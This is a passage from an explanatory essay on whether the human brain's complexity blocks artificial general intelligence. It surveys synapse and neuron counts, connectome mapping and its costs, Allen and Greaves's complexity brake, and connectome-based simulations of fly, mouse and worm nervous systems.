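# Is the complexity of the human brain a barrier to artificial general intelligence?

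## What the argument from brain complexity claims

The human brain is the only clear example of general intelligence, and it is among the most complicated objects scientists study. Since the 1940s, researchers have built artificial neural networks, programs that copy one or two features of nerve cells and omit nearly all the others. Almost every leading AI system now uses these networks.

Some neuroscientists, philosophers and engineers doubt that such simple parts can add up to human-level intelligence. They point to the brain's wiring, its specialised regions, the computing that goes on inside single nerve cells, and the billions of brain cells that are not nerve cells. Others reply that a machine can match what the brain does without copying how it does it. The disagreement bears on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and whether anything like present methods could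 produce it.

### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron, or nerve cell, passes electrical and chemical signals to other cells. It receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, which also partly process them. The inputs push the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down. When the voltage near the cell body rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along a fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron passes signals to another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes store a good part of memory. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

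Neurons work with the nervous system's other cells, which are called glia. One type, the star-shaped astrocyte, touches many synapses and can sense and change their activity. Neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as norepinephrine, change the responses of many neurons at once, whereas an ordinary synapse carries a fast message from one neuron to the next.

The artificial unit descends from a much barer picture of the neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could perform simple calculations. They were trying to explain the nervous system and laid a foundation for AI by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). A modern unit computes

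y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here the xᵢ are the inputs, each wᵢ is the weight of one connection, b is a constant that shifts the total, and f is a fixed function. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, b = −0.5, and an f that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. If the second input rises to 3, the total falls to −1.5, so the output is 0. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A training program repeatedly measures how wrong the network's output is and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

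The formula leaves out much of the biology, including the shape of a neuron's dendrites, the timing of the spikes it receives and the state of the nearest astrocyte. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts typical artificial networks near the bottom of its scale of biological detail, with a single type of neuron and no concept of time.

### What counts as AGI

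AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a capable human can. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has defined it in almost the same words. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided it into ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors.

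*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions of this sort on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that a focus on cognitive tasks excludes physical ones such as locomotion. The objection may well be right about the word "general", but it matters little to the question of brain complexity, where the comparison is with the human brain and whatever range of things it happens to be good at. More importantly, these definitions concern what a system can do and leave its inner workings open.

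Consciousness is a separate question, because a system might perform all those tasks without any subjective experience. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block, who think consciousness in silicon is extraordinarily unlikely, insist on this separation. Kevin Mitchell (2026) agrees with them on this point in *Could AI become conscious?*, but disputes much of the rest of their case.

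### Four claims that often run together

"The brain is too complex" can mean at least four things:

1. The size claim: the brain has so many neurons and synapses that machines cannot match its capacity.
2. The mechanism claim: simple networks lack mechanisms that matter for intelligence, for example computing inside dendrites or signalling by glia.
3. The discovery claim: the brain's design is so intricate that engineers will not work it out, or find anything as good, for a very long time.
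4. The in-principle claim: no computer could model what the brain does, however much anyone learned about it.

People easily switch between these claims. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, wrote an imaginary debate about AI forecasts that passes through three of them in a few lines. The optimist says that human brains are giant neural networks. The sceptic answers that glia and processes inside cells may matter, and that it is unclear how to fit them into deep learning. The optimist replies that size and training time seem to be what counts, and that the biggest network of the day is only a thousandth of the brain's size but networks are growing fast. The sceptic doubts that anyone knows what counts, and asks why engineers should manage quickly what took evolution billions of generations. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, kept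 some of the claims apart. His list of criticisms of his forecasts has separate entries for the complaint that the brain is too complicated and the complaint that software inherently cannot replicate some of its capabilities.

The four claims need different evidence. A count of synapses is relevant to the size claim, as is an estimate of the brain's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure for computers. Neither figure shows whether a simple network lacks some mechanism. An experiment on a dendrite might support the mechanism claim by showing that a neuron does more than a weighted sum. But if a group of ordinary artificial units can do the same job, the missing mechanism becomes a need for more units, and the dispute is about size again. The discovery claim could hold even if some program for AGI would run on present computers, because people might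 never find it. The in-principle claim is much stronger than the other three, since showing that AGI is hard, expensive or a century away does not support the claim that it is impossible.

### Copying a brain and building AGI

Much of the confusion about these claims comes from treating AGI as a project to copy the brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew a useful distinction between simulation and emulation, which Zanichelli, Schons and their co-authors still use. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, while an emulation matches them by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of detail.

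Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) when it receives the input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, update rule F and output rule G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. The model emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the states of the two are matched one to one. A table of stored answers could simulate a pocket calculator, but an emulation would have to go through the calculator's steps.

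Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because the diary contains too little information to reconstruct the brain that produced it. An emulation of the writer's brain would instead retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

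An engineer can build AGI without reproducing any particular person's answers or the causes behind them. The diary model's failure would defeat a project to preserve the diarist, but it is very weak evidence about whether some other system could do the diarist's job. AGI may require functional abstraction, which means keeping what a mechanism does for the whole system and leaving out how biology implements it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulators of old computers already work this way, reproducing what the processor and memory do with stored information and ignoring the electronics.

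The two projects also need different knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not an account of why the whole brain is intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point in an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, saying it is enough to know how each type of cell processes signals. Even that is hard to learn. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed as unresolved the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs, including whether it needs glia and neuromodulators. Brain copying could therefore stall for decades over missing data while AGI is achieved another way. Brain copying could also succeed first, producing a working copy that nobody understands.

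The definitions also help with the in-principle claim. The usual reply to it rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which states that an idealised computer, a Turing machine, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If the thesis is true and brain activity is such a computation, a program for it exists. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this would not show that the program is feasible to run. They also point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Under the strict definition, nobody can simulate such a system indefinitely. But real brains work despite being noisy, and a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain might have behaved. The problem is smaller still for AGI, which doesn't need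 to predict what one particular brain will do next.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, is the best-known version of the discovery claim. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science. The article disputes Kurzweil's prediction that accelerating technology would lead, around 2045, to a "singularity" in which machine intelligence vastly exceeds human intelligence. This would go beyond AGI, but the argument is mostly about the earlier step of creating human-level software.

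"The Singularity Isn't Near" first separates hardware from software. It argues that Kurzweil's projections depend on computers getting steadily faster, but that running today's programs faster would not make them smarter. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the research group AI Impacts (2015) identified three routes to smarter programs in the essay: scientists could understand the brain in detail and use it as a guide, they could duplicate a brain, or engineers could build something equivalent from scratch.

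Allen and Greaves argue that a "complexity brake" slows the route through understanding the brain. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, they have to extend their theories in more complicated ways, and each answer exposes harder problems. Breakthroughs such as the discovery of neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself) do happen, but far less regularly than improvements in computer chips. Allen and Greaves saw no sign of the massive acceleration in brain science needed to meet Kurzweil's date.

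They are no more optimistic about duplicating the brain. A good scan would show its structure, but building a working model also requires knowing how the parts behave, and researchers knew little about that. Sandberg and Bostrom had set out the same requirement three years earlier, with more confidence that someone would soon meet it.

The remaining option is to build general intelligence from scratch. Allen and Greaves observed that children acquire general knowledge first and refine it, while AI researchers had mostly built systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and tried to combine them, without much success. They expected progress to need many more discoveries and probably whole new research approaches, so the complexity brake would apply here too. They guessed that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near, which looks much too slow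 given what neural networks have done since.

Allen and Greaves argued about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, not whether it is possible in principle. They wrote that a full understanding of the brain is "not impossible", and that the growth in complexity must end one day because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a technologist who sided with Allen, reduced the dispute to whether exponential growth or the complexity brake would prevail.

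AI Impacts objected that the essay offers no comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI were advancing. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, it doesn't follow that the work will take more than 34 years. A more basic weakness is the premise that nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. The brake on understanding slows AI only to the extent that AI depends on understanding, and evolution produced the human brain without any. Like evolution, training a network is a kind of search. The engineer specifies a goal and a procedure but may have little idea how the finished network reaches its answers.

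Kurzweil instead replied that engineers need neither copy nor explain every part of the brain. In his view, they can study how the types of neuron work and how the larger modules connect, then borrow whatever methods prove useful for AI. He also estimated from the size of the genome that the brain's underlying design is much simpler than its finished wiring suggests. His position still gives brain science a large role in building AGI, so the complexity brake is a stronger objection to it than to the view that AGI will need little help from biology.

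### Two questions for any feature of the brain

Kokotajlo rejects the form of these arguments, in which someone names a property of the brain that seems important, notes that nobody can build it into AI and that evolution took ages to produce it, and concludes that advanced AI is far off. He thinks this is almost no evidence. He argues that even if a simple network ten times the brain's size would be enough, evolution would still have produced an intricate, compact brain, because one ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. The brain would therefore look just as mysterious whether or not its intricacy was necessary.

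An appeal to a feature of the brain therefore succeeds only if AGI needs the feature and engineers would fail for a long time to supply it, even with large enough networks and enough training time. (Kokotajlo wrote of "transformative AI", a looser target that sufficiently powerful research tools could also meet, but the same two conditions apply.) The mechanism claim usually comes with evidence about the first condition, and the discovery claim concerns the second. Evidence that a mechanism matters to the brain often addresses neither condition, because a machine might not need a mechanism that is vital to an animal.

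A feature of the brain can easily be necessary for AGI without being hard enough to engineer to be a barrier. Suppose that in 2023 someone had named the brain's capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems as the barrier. AGI certainly needs that capacity, and OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model that year, received none of the ten points for it under the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues. But GPT-5 received seven in 2025, so engineers had supplied most of the capacity within two years. Kokotajlo's own example is flight control, which aircraft needed but which was not hard enough to hold them back.

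Kokotajlo also sketched a better argument, based on the fact that people learn from far less data than networks do. The argument for need would be that AI cannot run companies or design new chips if it learns so slowly that its skills are obsolete by the time it has them. The argument about supply would be that researchers have tried for decades to close the gap, and that although larger networks do learn from less data, the trend leaves them short of humans even after they grow by several orders of magnitude. He called this a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had made up plausible factual claims for it without checking them, and partly because some of them looked false to him.

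Kokotajlo's questions put the burden of proof on the sceptic, but a sceptic's failure to show that some feature is both necessary and out of reach doesn't prove that no such feature exists. Kokotajlo regarded the amount of "special sauce" that advanced AI needs, beyond size and training time, as the biggest source of uncertainty about when it will arrive.

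## How large the brain's wiring is

### Counting neurons and synapses

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four brains. The researchers dissolved the tissue in detergent, which left the cells' nuclei floating free, and shook the liquid to spread them evenly. They then counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, using a marker for a protein in the nuclei of most neurons to estimate what share belonged to neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the same procedure in carnivores and notes that its results agree well with those of slower methods.

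In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely re-examines the estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. The four brains behind it all came from men and contained between 79 and 95 billion neurons. With so few brains, the average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with none above 73 billion. Goriely finds no clear explanation for the gap, and lists undetected errors in the procedure among the possible causes. He concludes that the human average is between 61 and 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects a comparison with machines. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that elephants have 257 billion neurons.

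Synapse counts are much less certain. Published totals for the human brain mostly fall between 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) and 10¹⁵. Researchers count the synapses in small tissue samples and scale up. The samples usually come from the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's folded outer layer. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* multiplies 20 billion neocortical neurons by an average of 7,000 synapses each to get 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex. The neocortex accounts for about 80% of the brain's volume but only 44% of its energy use, so the whole brain might have 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses, or 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

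Some higher totals come from applying the neocortical average to every neuron in the brain, which yields about 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is probably a mistake, because only about 19% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a few synapses each. The total also depends on age. One estimate gives a three-year-old 10¹⁵ synapses and an adult 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴.

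Estimates also depend on which neurons are sampled. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published averages from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron, the highest from a study of only 158 neurons in the cortex. Because every synapse joins two neurons, anyone who counts both the inputs and the outputs of each neuron has to halve the total.

### From tissue to connectome

Counting synapses doesn't reveal which neurons they join. Researchers need a connectome for that, and they have to cut up the brain to make one. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps a piece of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a diseased area underneath.

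The team first preserved the tissue's structure with chemicals and stained it with heavy metals to make it visible under an electron microscope. They then set it in resin and cut it into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, roughly 2,000 times thinner than a human hair. They needed an electron microscope because light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and the gap between two neurons at a chemical synapse is only 20 to 40 nanometres wide. The electron microscope recorded pixels 4 nanometres across, using 61 beams at once to save time. Software then stitched together the images of each slice and aligned the slices.

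Artificial neural networks did most of the tracing. One network started from a point inside a cell and filled outward through the stack until it reached the cell's edges. This produced fragments, which the software joined into whole cells when they seemed to belong to the same one. Another network detected synapses. People checked some of its results and found that it had missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely.

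Tracing also produces two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins parts of different cells, for instance where an axon touches a dendrite. Human proofreaders fix both by comparing the traced shapes with the images. In the version that Shapson-Coe and colleagues analyzed, the 104 neurons they proofread needed an average of 504 corrections for splits and 257 for merges. Nobody has a connectome of a large brain, mainly because this work would have to be repeated for billions of neurons.

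### The largest maps so far

The human sample is about one cubic millimetre in volume and contains about 57,000 cells, including 16,000 neurons, and about 150 million synapses. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Almost none of the neurons have been proofread yet, so the map is good for studying the tissue in bulk but much less reliable for following a particular circuit.

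A mouse sample of similar size has more neurons and has had more corrections. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick wrote that it was impossible to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. People supervised the slicing in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and five electron microscopes ran for about six months. The resulting map covers about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

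By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million edits to the mouse map, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons. One axon can need 100 to 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader extending axons makes 400 to 600 edits a week, so a difficult axon can take about two weeks.

Complete connectomes exist only for much smaller brains. The table shows the state of connectome mapping in 2025, and its sizes come from the online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

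| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Most complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ | Complete, for about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | About 1 mm³ of cortex, partly proofread |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³ of cortex, 104 neurons proofread |

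### What a connectome costs

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are harder to map because they are larger and branch more. Max Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a proofreader spends 20 to 30 minutes on a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more on a mouse neuron. He estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

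In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and would take up to 17 years. The cost would be higher still at Schons's figure of $1,000 per neuron, which comes to $70 billion for 70 million neurons. Schons now thinks someone could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions.

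He bases the lower estimates on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can pick out synapses. The research organisation E11 Bio gives neurons combinations of proteins that act as coloured barcodes, which makes their branches easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER software scores whether a traced shape looks like a real neuron and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

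Cutting proofreading time eightyfold would not be enough by itself. If every mouse neuron took 40 hours to proofread, the whole brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or 35 million after the eightyfold cut. Many neurons are smaller and quicker to check, but a budget of $100 million still depends on software doing nearly all the proofreading. Schons says this too, and many experts he spoke to expect it to happen soon.

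He multiplies the mouse figure by about 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion, and he puts later ones in the tens of billions. His estimate may be too low, since a human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain and all of it has to be imaged. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a smaller project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. An Allen Institute article of May 2026 put a computer emulation of the human brain a few decades away.

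These are costs of copying a brain. The companies that built today's leading AI models did so without a connectome of any mammal.

### Pictures of the brain and a list of its connections

The size of the data can also mislead. The human sample is about a millionth of a brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*. At 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, images of a whole brain of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres would take up 1.4 to 2.1 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, which corresponds to storing two bytes for each point in the tissue. Their online summary gives half as much, which corresponds to one byte per point.

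Suppose someone had finished the tracing and wanted to keep only the wiring. They could number the neurons and, for each one, list the neurons it sends signals to and the strength of each synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is about 69 billion (strictly, a label of fixed length would need 37). Another 5 bits can record the strength. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would need

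10¹⁴ × (36 + 5) bits = 4.1 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 0.5 petabytes

The wiring list for the whole brain would therefore take up about a third as much space as the images of that one cubic millimetre. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the list would need about 5 petabytes. Nowinski's estimates are similar. He allows 9 to 14 bytes per synapse to identify both neurons and the exact points where they meet, and gets 0.4 to 0.6 petabytes for 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Adding the position and size of every synapse raises this to between 1 and 2 petabytes.

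The 5 bits for strength come from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They studied the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their strength shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The researchers used the size of the small bulge on the receiving side of each synapse as a stand-in for strength.

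The 17 pairs of synapses compared were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of about 8%, while sizes across all the synapses ranged over a factor of 60. That range fits about 26 distinguishable sizes, so specifying one takes about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). The sample is small and comes from one region of a rat's brain, but the total barely depends on this estimate. Even at 32 bits per strength, the list would take up only 0.85 petabytes.

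The images are millions of times larger because they record the brightness of every point in the tissue, whether or not it is relevant to a connection. In the human sample, they take up about 9 megabytes per synapse, compared with 5 bytes in the list. Axons fill nearly half of the sample's volume. Researchers need sharp pictures along the whole length of an axon to find out where it goes, but once they know, they can leave its route out of the list. The images are also highly repetitive, and Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that compress such data by a factor of up to 128.

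The list leaves out details that a working model would need, such as how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. But Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with very simple neurons would need only 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The zettabyte figure is the amount of data needed to find the wiring, which is a poor measure of how much information the wiring contains.

### Synapses and parameters

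By late 2025 the largest AI models had on the order of 10¹² parameters, according to Schons. Common estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from about 100 to 1,000 times that number. People often treat this ratio as a measure of how far AI still has to go, which assumes that a synapse and a parameter are the same sort of thing.

They do have something important in common: a synapse and a weight both set how strongly one unit affects another, and learning changes both.

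But an artificial network can use one parameter in many places. A language model applies the same weights to every word it reads, whereas a synapse serves only the two neurons it connects. To detect the same pattern in different parts of the visual field, a brain must build the same circuit many times, which raises its synapse count. The brain also sometimes uses several synapses where an artificial network would have one weight. In the human sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues found one axon that made 53 synapses on the same neuron, although 96.5% of the connections that the software found consisted of a single synapse.

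Synapses are also unreliable, since many spikes release no chemical. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a 10% chance of release would need to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they measured.

In another respect, a synapse can hold more than a parameter. The brain can grow new synapses and remove old ones, so it stores information in which neurons are connected. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts this capacity separately from the capacity of synaptic strength. *Cellular computation and cognition* describes the cortex as a table with 10¹⁰ rows and 10¹⁰ columns, filled almost entirely with zeros, and argues that treating the wiring as fixed would greatly underestimate what the brain can store. In most artificial networks, engineers choose the connections before training, and training changes only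 the weights.

Given these differences, nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. Even an agreed number would be of limited use, because size alone does not determine ability. An artificial network has the same number of parameters before training, when its output is useless, as after. A three-year-old may have several times as many synapses as an adult.

If a mouse's whole brain were as densely connected as its cortex, it would have about 2 × 10¹¹ synapses. A leading AI model has roughly five times as many parameters and can write computer programs, but the larger number doesn't enable it to control a mouse's body. A model might likewise fall well short of a person's abilities even with 10¹⁴ parameters, or come close to them with far fewer.

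## What a wiring diagram predicts and what it leaves out

The pattern of a brain's connections might reveal much more about its abilities than their number does. If researchers had a connectome and knew how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, they could calculate how activity would spread. Several teams have built computer models this way. Some of the models' predictions are very accurate, but others fail, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

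### From connectome to running model

The first step is to give every connection a sign and a strength. The sign is positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one. It depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases and the receiving neuron's receptors for it. Electron microscope images show very little about molecules, so fly researchers use software to predict the chemical. They usually estimate strength by counting synapses, so ten synapses between two neurons are treated as having twice the effect of five.

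The model also needs an equation for the neuron. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire equation:

T dv/dt = −(v − V₀) + g

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ is its resting value, g is the input from recent spikes, and T sets how quickly the voltage changes. Without input, v drifts back to V₀, which is the "leak". Each arriving spike adds an amount w to g, where w is the product of the connection's sign, its number of synapses, and the effect of one synapse. Between spikes, g fades according to τ dg/dt = −g. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, v returns to V₀, and the spike reaches the next neurons after a short delay.

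In one model of the fly brain, whether a neuron fires depends partly on when its inputs arrive. The neuron's voltage v rests at V₀, which is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when v passes −45 millivolts. Each excitatory synapse that receives a spike adds 0.275 millivolts to the input g, which decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage responds to g more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If a spike arrives through 100 excitatory synapses, it adds 27.5 millivolts to g, but g decays so quickly that v rises by only about 4.3 millivolts and the neuron does not fire. If a second spike arrives through the same synapses 10 milliseconds later, v is still raised from the first, so it passes the threshold and the neuron fires.

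Finally, the researchers make some of the model's sensory neurons fire, run the equations forward, and compare the result with recordings or behaviour from living animals.

### A model of the whole fruit fly brain

The constants above come from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons, using the same equation and constants for each. Every neuron is silent until something excites it. The researchers took nearly every number from the connectome or earlier work and were free to adjust only the effect of a single synapse.

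The researchers first tested feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When they made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

In a broader test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, in both the model and living flies. In the flies they used optogenetics, a technique that makes genetically altered neurons respond to light. The model predicted that 11 of the types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right 95% of the time, but predicting "no" for every type would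 have been right 87% of the time, so the 10 hits out of 11 are better evidence of the model's accuracy. Over all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% if this test is excluded.

Some of the correct predictions would have been hard to make just by looking at the map. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group excited the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron too, but they had not yet tested this in flies.

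The model missed a type of inhibitory neuron that makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by quieting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so an inhibitory neuron that fires alone has nothing to inhibit. The model also missed Usnea, a type of neuron that flies need for normal feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small protein fragments that neurons release and that can act on cells some distance away. When they reduced the activity in Usnea of a gene needed to make neuropeptides, feeding suffered as if they had silenced the neuron.

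### Training the missing numbers

Neurons differ in how fast they respond and how easily they become active, but a connectome doesn't show this. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) estimated these missing properties by training a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome set which neurons in the model were connected and by how many synapses. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, so training had to estimate only 734 numbers.

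The team adjusted those numbers until the network could estimate how things moved in short video clips, without giving it any recordings of a fly's neurons. They trained 50 versions from the same wiring and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether neurons respond more to brightening or dimming light, for all 32 types where experiments had settled the answer. The versions also identified the two known families of motion-detecting neurons and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding into them do not favor any direction of motion.

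The model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to make accurate predictions. With random values for the 734 numbers, it still correctly predicted which neurons prefer brightening or dimming, but it was poor at predicting which neurons respond to which direction. When the researchers supplied only the connections between types of neuron, and not those between individual neurons, even the trained versions predicted activity poorly.

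Even then, the 50 versions did not all work in the same way. One type of neuron, which responds to upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in some versions, downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the versions that matched real flies did only slightly better. The other versions fail as reproductions of a fly's visual system, but someone who only wanted a motion detector could use any of them.

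Sometimes a wiring diagram suggests what neurons do without a simulation. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used the connections of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system to predict that they help the fly detect the orientation of shapes. Recordings from living flies later confirmed the predicted function for three of the six types, according to *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026).

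### Fish, mice and simulated bodies

Zebrafish larvae may eventually allow a stricter test, because researchers can record activity from nearly all of a larva's brain and then map its wiring. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that data on both structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. No method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

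Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built a model of about 67,000 neurons from the mouse primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They combined wiring data with measurements of synapses and individual cells, then trained the model on brief recordings of neurons responding to moving stripes. The model then reproduced responses to natural scenes and to contrasts that were not in the training data. This is encouraging, but the training recordings came from the same area whose responses the model was supposed to predict.

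Other researchers connect a model to a simulated body, so that its movements change what it senses next. By 2025, embodied models based on the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could reproduce specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that detailed models of the fly's body now exist too, so a whole simulated brain could be joined to a body. However, if researchers adjust the unknown numbers until the body crawls properly, they have shown only that the wiring is compatible with crawling. Other wiring might have worked just as well. Ruling this out requires comparisons with shuffled networks, like those in the fly feeding experiment.

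A model can also be tested on the worm's neurons alone. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the neurons that switch the worm between moving forward and reversing. Without any stimulus, the neurons for forward movement settled at higher activity than those for reversing, which matches the forward bias that earlier research had found in the worm's own network.

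### How signals spread through a worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest case for predicting activity from wiring, because it has few neurons and researchers have studied its connectome for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this by using light to activate neurons in the head one at a time, while watching the other neurons through a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell becomes active. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

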